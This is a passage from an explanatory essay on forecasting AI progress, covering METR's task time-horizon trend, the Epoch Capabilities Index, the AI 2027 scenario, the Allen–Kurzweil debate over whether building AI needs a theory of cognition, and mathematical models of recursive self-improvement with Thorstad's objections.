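Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of each system's ability, which involve no conversion into hours. After rescaling, the points almost coincided with METR's original chart, more closely than their own improved estimates of the horizons did. This supports the trend, because steady growth in ability doesn't depend on the awkward stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, but it weakens the case for reading the vertical axis literally. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate with human time on tasks longer than those in the suite, and the projection to a working month depends on that assumption.

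### Exponential, or something else?

METR fitted a straight line, a hyperbola and an exponential to the time horizons of models released from early 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR also considers a logistic curve a poor choice, because growth in the time horizon has shown no sign of slowing, and until it does, tiny changes in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the chart, but the ceiling could still be close.

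Growth sped up after March 2025, which makes the comparison with a hyperbola less decisive. A hyperbola would produce a shrinking doubling time, but so would a single change in how companies train their models, after which growth would settle into a faster exponential. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a plausible candidate, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. To tell the two explanations apart, forecasters need to know whether the doubling time is still falling. The 3.6 months METR reported in November is longer than the 89 days it reported in January, but the two figures come from different tasks and different periods, so the comparison is inconclusive.

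The choice of curve matters much more for long projections than for short ones. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 15 per cent less time than the one before, growth is hyperbolic, and any number of doublings would finish within 4/0.15, or about 27, months. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach a working month after 11 months, compared with 14 for a constant four-month doubling time. That three-month difference is small compared with the uncertainty in a single measurement such as that of Opus 4.6. The horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after 18 months, compared with 28 for the constant doubling time.

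### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks progress with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which also uses item-response theory but combines many benchmarks into one score instead of relying on human time. The index can compare two systems tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other systems link those benchmarks. It draws on much more evidence than METR's suite, but its points have no everyday meaning, unlike the hours METR uses.

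Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. According to a METR investigation described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own index has climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Naam thinks much of this speedup was Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

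Naam also cites a rule of thumb linking the index to the time horizon. Among the models METR has tested, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points one every 3.7 months, close to METR's own figures. Progress that is linear in index points is therefore exponential in hours. Because the rule is derived from the models METR tested, the match doesn't independently confirm the doubling time, but it does suggest that the steady rise isn't limited to one set of software tasks.

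### How the forecasts have done

In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, published predictions for the year. The best horizon at the time was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 in case growth had sped up. She gave an 80 per cent chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. Less than two months later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative, since Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. If the estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is right, the horizon was near the upper end of her range before the year was over. Growth that year was faster than the seven-month trend implied, even though the trend was based on good data.

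AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, erred in the other direction. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, uses the horizon to forecast from benchmarks when AI research will be automated. The forecasters decide how long a horizon AI would need before it could take over the programming at an AI company, then estimate when the trend will reach that length. For the period after that, they use a process model in which the automated work speeds up further progress. The original scenario assumed that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially.

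AI progress soon fell behind AI 2027's projections. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, reported that GPT-5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter replied that AI 2027 projected four hours by the end of that year, and could not see how any model would reach that in time. Another noted that the scenario expected 85 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, by the end of August, but the best score at the time was about 75 per cent.

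The sceptical commenter was right about 2025. When METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart that December, the model's 80 per cent horizon was still under half an hour. But Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so AI 2027's line was then only a few months early. The gap has since widened again. On Naam's reading of the original chart, AI should have been finishing tasks that take people months by November 2026, but METR's new figure is about a week. An exponential has fit this measure better than the steeper curve.

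Some readers who look at a different part of the AI 2027 scenario judge it more favorably. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, several months ahead of the scenario's timetable.

### The gap between test tasks and real work

Critics' main objection to these forecasts is that METR's tasks are too tidy to represent the work that AI would have to take over. Until late 2026 they had few measurements to support this. OpenAI and Google have since published success rates for the tasks their own staff give to AI agents. From these, Naam estimates that the time horizon at 80 per cent success is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and broken tools. Estimates derived from METR's trend using the capabilities index are 41 times as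 long as his figure for Google and 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI.

Part of this gap comes from whom METR times. It times people who are new to a problem, and specialists might finish up to ten times faster, as both METR and AI 2027's forecasters recognised. The messiness of real work has to explain the remaining factor of three or four. The November update shows the same weakness. METR asked models to design new tests for its researchers to use, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, since Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But there are still too few judgement tasks to fit a trend.

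If real work lagged METR's tasks by a constant factor, forecasters could still use the trend by adding a fixed delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, the same abilities would appear in real work 20 months later. Naam argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon lengthened far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, and Faisal reports Naam's estimate that the gap has roughly tripled since June. If he is right, METR's doubling time doesn't apply to real work, and a fixed delay can't correct for the difference.

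OpenAI's figures suggest faster progress at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they completed about a quarter to a third of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as the original METR trend. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand to agents as the models improved, so a changing mix of work could explain some of the rise, or some of the slow progress that Naam sees at 80 per cent.

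## The case that a forecast needs an account of cognition

Kurzweil extends a curve for the price of computing and METR's researchers extend one for the length of tasks, and neither method requires a theory of what intelligence is. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves thought a forecast couldn't do without one. In October 2011 they published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review, arguing that Kurzweil's date of 2045 was much too early. Long extracts appear in *Existential risk from AI* and, alongside Kurzweil's reply, in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011). The argument has five steps:

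1. Faster hardware is not enough for a singularity, because running today's software faster doesn't make it smarter.
2. A singularity therefore needs better software.
3. Nobody can write that software without first having a scientific understanding of human cognition.
4. This understanding comes slowly, because it gets harder to extend as it deepens.
5. Researchers therefore won't have it in time for a singularity in 2045.

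Hardly anyone thinks hardware alone is enough. Kurzweil himself says it isn't, and Chalmers thinks software is the main obstacle. The disagreement is about whether researchers need a theory of cognition before they can write the software, and how soon they could have one.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* separates three ways of getting the software. Researchers could work out how the brain produces thought, copy a brain closely enough that the copy thinks, or build something equally capable from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045. They argued that copying a brain would take more than a good scan. Their article, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* covers, gives the example of a bird. An engineer with a complete diagram of its anatomy still could not simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together. As for building from scratch,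 they thought AI programs were too brittle. A medical program could hold detailed knowledge of the human body and still be unable to infer that a tightrope walker has good balance.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves expected slow progress because of what they called the complexity brake, the claim that understanding a natural system gets harder the deeper one goes. Each new level of detail requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Their main example is the brain. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more neural variation they find.

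They add that discoveries about the brain come unpredictably, between long periods of slow laboratory work, and that some force scientists to reconsider what they thought they had settled. Their examples include long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that are active together), the arrangement of cells in the cortex into columns, and the brain's ability to rewire itself.

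The brake would slow progress without stopping it. Suppose the first level of understanding takes one unit of research and each further level takes twice as much as the one before, so reaching level n takes 2^n − 1 units in total. If the total amount of research doubles every ten years, scientists gain about one level a decade, so exponentially growing effort produces only steady progress. With a stronger brake, where each level takes four times as much research as the one before, they gain about one level every twenty years.

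To show that 2045 is too early, Allen and Greaves would need to know how steeply the difficulty rises, how fast research grows and how many levels remain, but they estimate none of these. AI Impacts similarly objects that without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, nobody can tell whether slow progress with far to go will miss a particular date. It also points out that people with at least as much expertise as Allen disagree with him about the pace.

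### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine about a week later with *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book. Kurzweil had written the book to answer earlier critics, some of whom had said that software was not advancing and that the brain was too complicated.

Allen and Greaves had pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, and that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil answered that most scientific laws describe the combined effect of many unpredictable events. Nobody can say where a single gas molecule will be, but the laws of thermodynamics precisely predict the behaviour of the whole gas. He argued that the overall trend in price and performance is likewise predictable, even though individual projects are not.

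Kurzweil's comparison of his law to the gas laws overstates how reliable his law is. Among N independent particles, random deviations shrink relative to the total as 1/√N, so physicists can predict the behaviour of 10^22 molecules to about one part in a hundred billion. Far fewer projects advance computing, and they aren't independent, since companies copy one another and buy from the same suppliers. Physicists also know when the simple gas laws fail, such as when a gas is about to condense, while Kurzweil has no comparable account for his law.

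Kurzweil's argument about the brain is stronger. He took Allen to mean that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique, which he called impossible because the genome is far too small to hold such a design. He estimated the size of the brain's design at 100 million bytes in his 2005 book, 23 million in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, and about 50 million in a passage that Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes. The variation hardly matters, since even the largest figure is tiny compared with the brain's 100 trillion connections.

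Kurzweil argues that the brain's design must repeat. He counts about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and billions of repeated patterns of neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. The genome specifies processes that begin with random connections and then organise themselves. If he is right, a researcher who understood one of the repeated units would understand much of the brain.

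Kurzweil also denied wanting to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it, and he thought researchers had made a good start on that understanding. Besides Watts's model of hearing, the 2005 book describes models of several dozen brain regions, in a chapter that Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reproduces in part.

The size of the genome limits how much of the brain's design can be innate, but a short description can still be very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, and players have studied the game for centuries without exhausting it. Researchers also can't read the brain's design off the genome. Skepticblog notes that Kurzweil and his critic, the biologist PZ Myers, agree that researchers have to examine the brain itself. Nobody can tell from the genome how long that will take, which is what Kurzweil and Allen disagreed about.

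In his reply, Kurzweil conceded that experience and learning add a significant amount of information to what the genome supplies, and he observed that the same is true of AI systems. This now looks like his most important concession, because modern language models fit the description well. The code that defines a model is short, and nearly everything the model can do depends on billions of numbers learned in training.

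### Getting the software without the theory

Other critics deny that anyone has to understand cognition first. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves's example of a bird is meant to rule this out, since a scan of the parts doesn't show how they behave. But researchers could study how each type of neuron responds, add this to the scan and run the simulation without knowing why the whole brain thinks. Cannon's reply therefore reduces the understanding required but doesn't eliminate it, because researchers would still need a good theory of neurons.

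Training requires even less understanding. An engineer writes a program with many adjustable numbers, measures how wrong its outputs are on a batch of examples, and changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions the program can do the task, even if nobody knows how the task is done. The engineer only needs to understand the training procedure. Technology has often come before the theory that explains it. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century before physicists developed thermodynamics, and farmers bred cattle for thousands of years before anyone had heard of genes.

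In the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a commenter thought Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence as a condition for a singularity. The commenter added that by the time an AI system could make the inference about the tightrope walker, human-level AI would probably not be far off.

### Dreyfus and the record of earlier forecasts

Allen and Greaves assume that people must describe intelligence before they can build it. Arguments based on this assumption are almost as old as AI. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, started from a conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The organisers shared Allen and Greaves's assumption but expected the description to be much easier, and thought that ten researchers could make a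 significant advance in one summer.

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in *Alchemy and AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. He argued that people, unlike computers, recognise objects through unconscious processes, rely on context to judge what matters, and understand sentences that are ambiguous on paper. He thought computers couldn't cope with such ambiguity. He also argued that early successes in the field's short history had repeatedly led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He expected the optimism of 1965 to fade in the same way.

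*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons. His predictions were much better than those of the Dartmouth organisers. But the paper also found that a reader in 1965 would have had good grounds to dismiss him, because the organisers were leading experts with a careful plan, while he was an outsider who ridiculed the field.

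Dreyfus also went too far when he suggested that computers might be close to their limit and concluded that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines with digital technology. By 2014, digital computers could beat every human chess player, produce understandable translations of most passages, and win at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz full of ambiguous clues.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They split the forecasts into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing until 2011 for each to come true. Of the 531 judgements, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues consider 42 per cent impressive because many of the forecasts were quite specific, but reviews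 that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model of continuing exponential growth in computing deserves more trust than his personal judgement.

His broader law of accelerating returns did badly on another test, in which they imagined small changes to history and asked whether the law would still have held. A meteor impact or a burst of radiation could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years. A second, worse Black Death could have stopped the Renaissance. If a general law had fixed the pace of both evolution and technology, such accidents could not have mattered, so they judged the law "almost certainly in error". Moore's law passes the same test, because it is hard to imagine a technological civilisation lasting through the past fifty years without making computers exponentially better.

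Dreyfus's account of human thought helped him see what the programs of 1965 lacked, but he couldn't use it to predict what engineers would invent later. Allen and Greaves couldn't predict this in 2011 either. They described the weaknesses of existing software well, but assumed that only a theory of cognition could fix them.

### Arguments that learning cannot be enough

More recent sceptics accept that engineers train AI systems instead of writing out every rule, but argue that training cannot produce a human-like mind. Iris van Rooij and colleagues offer a mathematical proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that does what a person might do noticeably more often than it would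 by chance. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no method can reliably find one in a practical amount of time.

The proof uses a reduction, showing that a fast solution to one problem would also solve a second problem that mathematicians have already shown to be hard. The hard problem gives a source of examples and a guarantee that either some short program fits them perfectly or no short program does better than chance. The task is to decide which is true. An engineer with a fast learning method could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. A score clearly above chance would show that a perfect program exists.

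This second problem is NP-hard. A fast solution to it would yield fast solutions to a huge class of other problems, and most computer scientists believe no such solutions exist. If they are right, the time needed for learning must grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the situations involved. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems people build in the near future are at best "decoys", which may look human-like but don't capture human cognition.

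In his rebuttal, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy argues that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the examples. The second problem is hard because its examples could come from any source, including one designed to defeat learning. Human behaviour is only one source, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones. Finding the shortest route through an arbitrary list of cities is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies use software that finds excellent routes. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and allow for the built-in biases that make a particular learning system better at finding some patterns than others.

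Without those repairs, the theorem gives little reason to doubt that learning from human data can work. Even a sound version might not affect singularity forecasts, because they concern what machines will do. A decoy that did a chemist's work would affect the world as a chemist does, whether or not it thought like one.

In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024), the biologist Johannes Jaeger bases his objection on the nature of life. He argues that living things have agency because they build and maintain themselves, which gives them goals of their own, while an algorithm gets its goal from someone else. Living things are also inseparable from their bodies, whereas engineers design computers to keep software as separate from hardware as possible. Living things inhabit what he calls a large world, in which most problems are poorly defined and an organism must work out for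 itself what matters, while algorithms operate in a small world where every problem is already defined. Jaeger concludes that true general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come from the current approach to AI.

Kurzweil's forecasts rely on the opposite view of the mind. "A person is a software program," he told Rolling Stone, in an interview that *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes. If Jaeger is right, no amount of extra computing would give an algorithm the kind of agency that living things have.

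It is less clear that lacking agency would stop machines from doing anything a forecaster cares about. Armstrong and colleagues raise this question about the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which Searle follows written instructions to answer questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. His answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he wouldn't understand them, and he argued that the same would be true of a computer program. Armstrong and colleagues observe that his argument places no limit on how well a program can perform.

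Jaeger's point about goals has the same weakness, since a machine could design its successor even if people had given it that goal. His point about the large world is easier to test, because it implies that AI systems should struggle when nobody has defined the problem for them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, which gives this some support. But Opus 5.5's progress at designing tests suggests that any such limit has not yet stopped improvement.

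### What large models changed

Large language models are the best test so far of Allen and Greaves's argument. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections of human writing, then train them further by rewarding good answers. Neither stage uses a theory of how people think. The models are artificial neural networks, which borrow the idea of simple connected units from the brain, but that idea dates from the 1940s and is much less than the scientific understanding Allen and Greaves had in mind.

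The systems this process produced can translate, write programs and answer questions on almost any subject. They have no trouble with the tightrope walker example. By METR's measurements, the best can complete some software tasks that take people days.

This is strong evidence against the premise that engineers need a scientific understanding of cognition before they can build broadly capable software. Present systems may still lack something essential to human-level intelligence that only a theory of cognition will supply, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it was in 2011. Allen and Greaves took the brittleness of AI programs outside their specialities as a sign that the theory was missing. Training has since removed much of that brittleness, even though researchers still have no such theory.

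Kurzweil's position is only somewhat stronger than Allen's, because he too relied mainly on brain research and disagreed with Allen mostly about how fast that research would progress.

Some critics have changed their minds. After reading Kurzweil's 2005 book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far*, in which he allowed that superintelligent AI might exist in a century but thought it less likely than enthusiasts supposed. In a later post, he writes that a decade earlier it was far from obvious that known methods would work so well with just faster computers and much more data. One of his examples is a program that learned to beat all humans at Go without training on any human games. He thinks intellectual honesty requires people to update their views in response. He has become less certain himself, and says he does not know how many more human abilities AI will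 match through further increases in computing power.

A narrower version of the complexity brake is still plausible. Human writing contains the results of a great deal of thinking, so where there are enough examples, a model can get around the brake by learning patterns of reasoning that nobody has explained. In Go, a program can learn from its own games without human examples because the rules determine who has won. The brake could still slow AI in areas that have neither enough examples nor a clear test of success, such as original research whose value takes years to become clear. It could also slow AI research itself, as Allen and Greaves expected, if each improvement in training is harder to find than the last.

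### Building intelligence and forecasting it

Forecasters may need a theory of intelligence to predict when human-level AI will arrive, even if engineers don't need one to build it. John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, made this distinction in a response to Kurzweil in *The Reality Club* (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002). He agreed that people would develop human-level AI and that it would revolutionise society, but he objected to putting a date on it because it required fundamental conceptual advances. He wrote that it might take five years or 500, although he doubted it would take 500.

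Myers (2010) raised the same problem in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. Kurzweil had predicted that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, and he complained that Myers had reported the figure as one decade. Myers replied that the correction made no difference, because Kurzweil had given no reason for any date beyond a vague appeal to exponential growth.

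The success of large models doesn't refute McCarthy's argument. In 2002 nobody had shown that a network trained on vast amounts of text would acquire such broad abilities. A forecaster who predicted the growth of computing power perfectly could have said when such training would become affordable, but not that it would work.

A forecast can succeed without a theory once a method exists and keeps improving. Armstrong and colleagues call Moore's law a highly successful model of this kind. Extrapolating from METR's chart has also worked well over short periods. But Armstrong and colleagues found that forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive generally contained little useful information, and that experts' forecasts did not visibly differ from those of non-experts. In their case studies, explicit models did better than expert intuition, and every forecaster was overconfident.

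Forecasters would now benefit most from a theory of what training produces, which need not explain human cognition. It would identify which abilities improve with more computing, which depend on human examples, and which need a kind of feedback that developers don't know how to provide. With such a theory, forecasters could have predicted whether progress in programming would carry over to research judgement, instead of having to wait for METR's November results.

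## Models of how intelligence would improve itself

Some forecasters model the feedback loop that would drive an intelligence explosion. They ask how much a more capable AI system would speed up the work of building its successor, and use the answer to project the path of progress. This requires only an estimate of how the ability to design AI changes as AI improves, not a theory of how minds work.

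Chalmers, who distrusted hardware trends as a guide to dates, built his 2010 argument on this loop. The full version adds a first premise, that AI as intelligent as an average person will exist within centuries. It then allows decades for AI to surpass the most intelligent person, and further decades for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human. Each premise assumes that no disaster, lack of interest, deliberate ban or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Chalmers deliberately set wide time limits. He said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

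He supports the premise about human-level AI by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it faster. For the step past human level, he relies on "extendible" methods, which are ways of making intelligence that people can easily improve. Sexual reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

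The step to superintelligence relies on repeated improvement. If each system can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations, which Chalmers suggests as one possible standard for superintelligence. This assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one for critics to attack. If the gains instead halved each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent.

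Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one class of systems over perhaps a hundred generations. He also shows how to make the argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires that one ability, such as programming, improve itself, and that the abilities people care about rise with it. He thinks such a rise is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

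### An equation for the loop

Researchers often write the loop as a differential equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the AI system's capability, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r is the strength of the feedback. If every generation takes the same time, Chalmers's steady 10 per cent gains correspond to r = 1.

Each time A doubles, its doubling time changes by a factor of 2^(1 − r). If r is 1, the doubling time stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. For example, A grows as the square of time if r is ½, and linearly if r is 0. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times add up to a finite total, so growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

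Ord explains how recent modellers get r from the economics of research. They start with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The parameter β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With the same number of researchers, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by 24 per cent if β is 0.4 and by 43 per cent if β is 0.8.

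Now suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for how efficiently they use computing power. A stock of computing power C can then do the work of CA researchers, so any gain in efficiency enlarges the workforce. Substituting L = CA gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, this has the same form as the first equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Whether growth explodes therefore depends on whether λ is greater than β.

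When efficiency doubles, so does the workforce, and with λ = 0.6 its output rises by about half. If β = 0.4, the growing difficulty of finding ideas offsets only part of this gain, so the growth rate ends up 15 per cent higher than before the doubling, and r is 1.2. If β = 0.8, the growing difficulty outweighs the gain, so the growth rate ends up 13 per cent lower, and r is 0.8. The table shows how long efficiency would take to grow in each case if the first doubling took a year.

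| Growth in efficiency | β = 0.4 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 32-fold | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| About 1,000-fold | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| About 1,000,000-fold | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| Infinite | 7.7 years | never | never |

A modest change in β can determine whether a millionfold gain takes seven years or a century. Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy. If the true values lie anywhere near the border between these outcomes, it will be extremely hard to tell from the data which to expect.

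### Loops that take time

The equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every tiny gain in capability immediately helped to produce the next. But real feedback loops take time. Companies need months to train a better model, and designing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. Ord's August 2026 paper works out what difference these delays make.

Under the rule dA/dt = A², a quantity that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one unit of time. Suppose instead that each cycle of improvement takes one unit of time and adds A² only at the end. The quantity then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. It grows much faster than an exponential but is finite at every date, however much each cycle adds, because only a finite number of cycles fits into any finite period.

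Ord calls the time one loop takes the generation time. Growth can become infinite by a finite date only if generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition. The condition fails if the nth loop takes 1/n years, because the total is infinite, but it holds if the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years, because the total is about 100 years. The only other requirement is that A has no ceiling. The gain from each loop can shrink as long as the gains add up to infinity.

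A falling doubling time is therefore not evidence that capability will become infinite at some date. If every loop takes a year but each multiplies capability by more than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while capability stays finite at every date. If METR's doubling time for the time horizon kept falling, this would show only that the time horizon was growing faster than exponentially.

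The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave a well-known example of generation times that do shrink fast enough. Hutter considers it the most compelling argument for a singularity. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the engineering. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems now think twice as fast, so they need only one year for the second doubling, half a year for the third, and so on:

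2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Speed becomes infinite after four years. Moravec found that speed doesn't have to grow exponentially from one generation to the next for this to happen. It is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first, but n times as fast is not enough.

Now suppose that no loop can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years. The fifth would have taken six and a half weeks but now takes three months, as does every later one, so from then on speed grows at an ordinary exponential rate, 16-fold a year. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. They are 512 times as fast after five years and about 540 million times as fast after ten.

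Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that connects it to its tools, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He finds it plausible that AI progress would start as an exponential at the pace of human research and speed up as AI took over more of the work. Once generation times could shrink no further, it would settle into a faster exponential, then level off near some ceiling. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, ten years of progress would happen in one.

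In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord cites, Kurzweil preferred a model in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W log W, which produces double-exponential growth. This formula would follow, for example, if there were W researchers and each one's contribution grew with log W because they benefit from one another's discoveries.

In a continuous equation, W log W gives growth that is faster than exponential but finite, though small changes to the formula can alter this result. If W is raised to any fixed power above 1 instead, growth reaches infinity, and a little extra duplication among researchers could push growth below exponential. Once loops take time, faster-than-exponential but finite growth is no longer a special case, because it happens whenever the gains from each loop grow more than proportionally and the generation time can't shrink to zero. Kurzweil's doubts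 about infinite growth are therefore better supported than the formula he used to express them.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has justified the growth rates needed for self-improving AI to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such extraordinary claims need correspondingly strong evidence.

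One of Thorstad's main objections is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to fewer than one. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, so chip-makers kept Moore's law going only by enormously increasing their research. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves rather than from who is working on them.

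Modellers already allow for this with β, as Thorstad acknowledges, and the outcome depends on how β compares with λ. His example of Moore's law supports the other side fairly well. If the number of transistors doubles every two years for 43 years, it doubles 21.5 times. If research productivity fell eighteenfold while this pace held, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, which is 4.2 doublings. The number of transistors therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. If chips had been doing the research, each doubling of their power would have supplied far more extra effort than the next doubling needed.

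Thorstad could reply that the ratio won't last, and he notes that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. He could also raise his objection about bottlenecks, which is that chips can't supply everything needed to make better chips. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

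Bottlenecks are a strong reason to doubt infinite growth or a thousandfold acceleration of research, but a weaker reason to doubt a tenfold acceleration, which the nine-tenths example allows. Software research may also face fewer physical delays than chip-making, although researchers still need computers to test their ideas.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a milder outcome, in which AI becomes central to AI development but progress looks closer to linear than exponential. It argues that friction builds up and that adding agents and computing power to a problem produces more and more repetition. In Jones's equation, λ would then fall as companies run more copies of similar models, which would lower r. The essay also relies on a version of the complexity brake.

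Thorstad's criticism of the positive arguments is harder to answer. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small advantage in design ability was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. The comparison also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design computers.

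Bostrom had more detailed arguments, but one of the most important relied on a mistake. Harris explains in *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, that design effort had been growing while the capacity of computers doubled every 18 months, but Bostrom assumed it had stayed roughly constant. If it had, increasing the effort should make doublings come faster.

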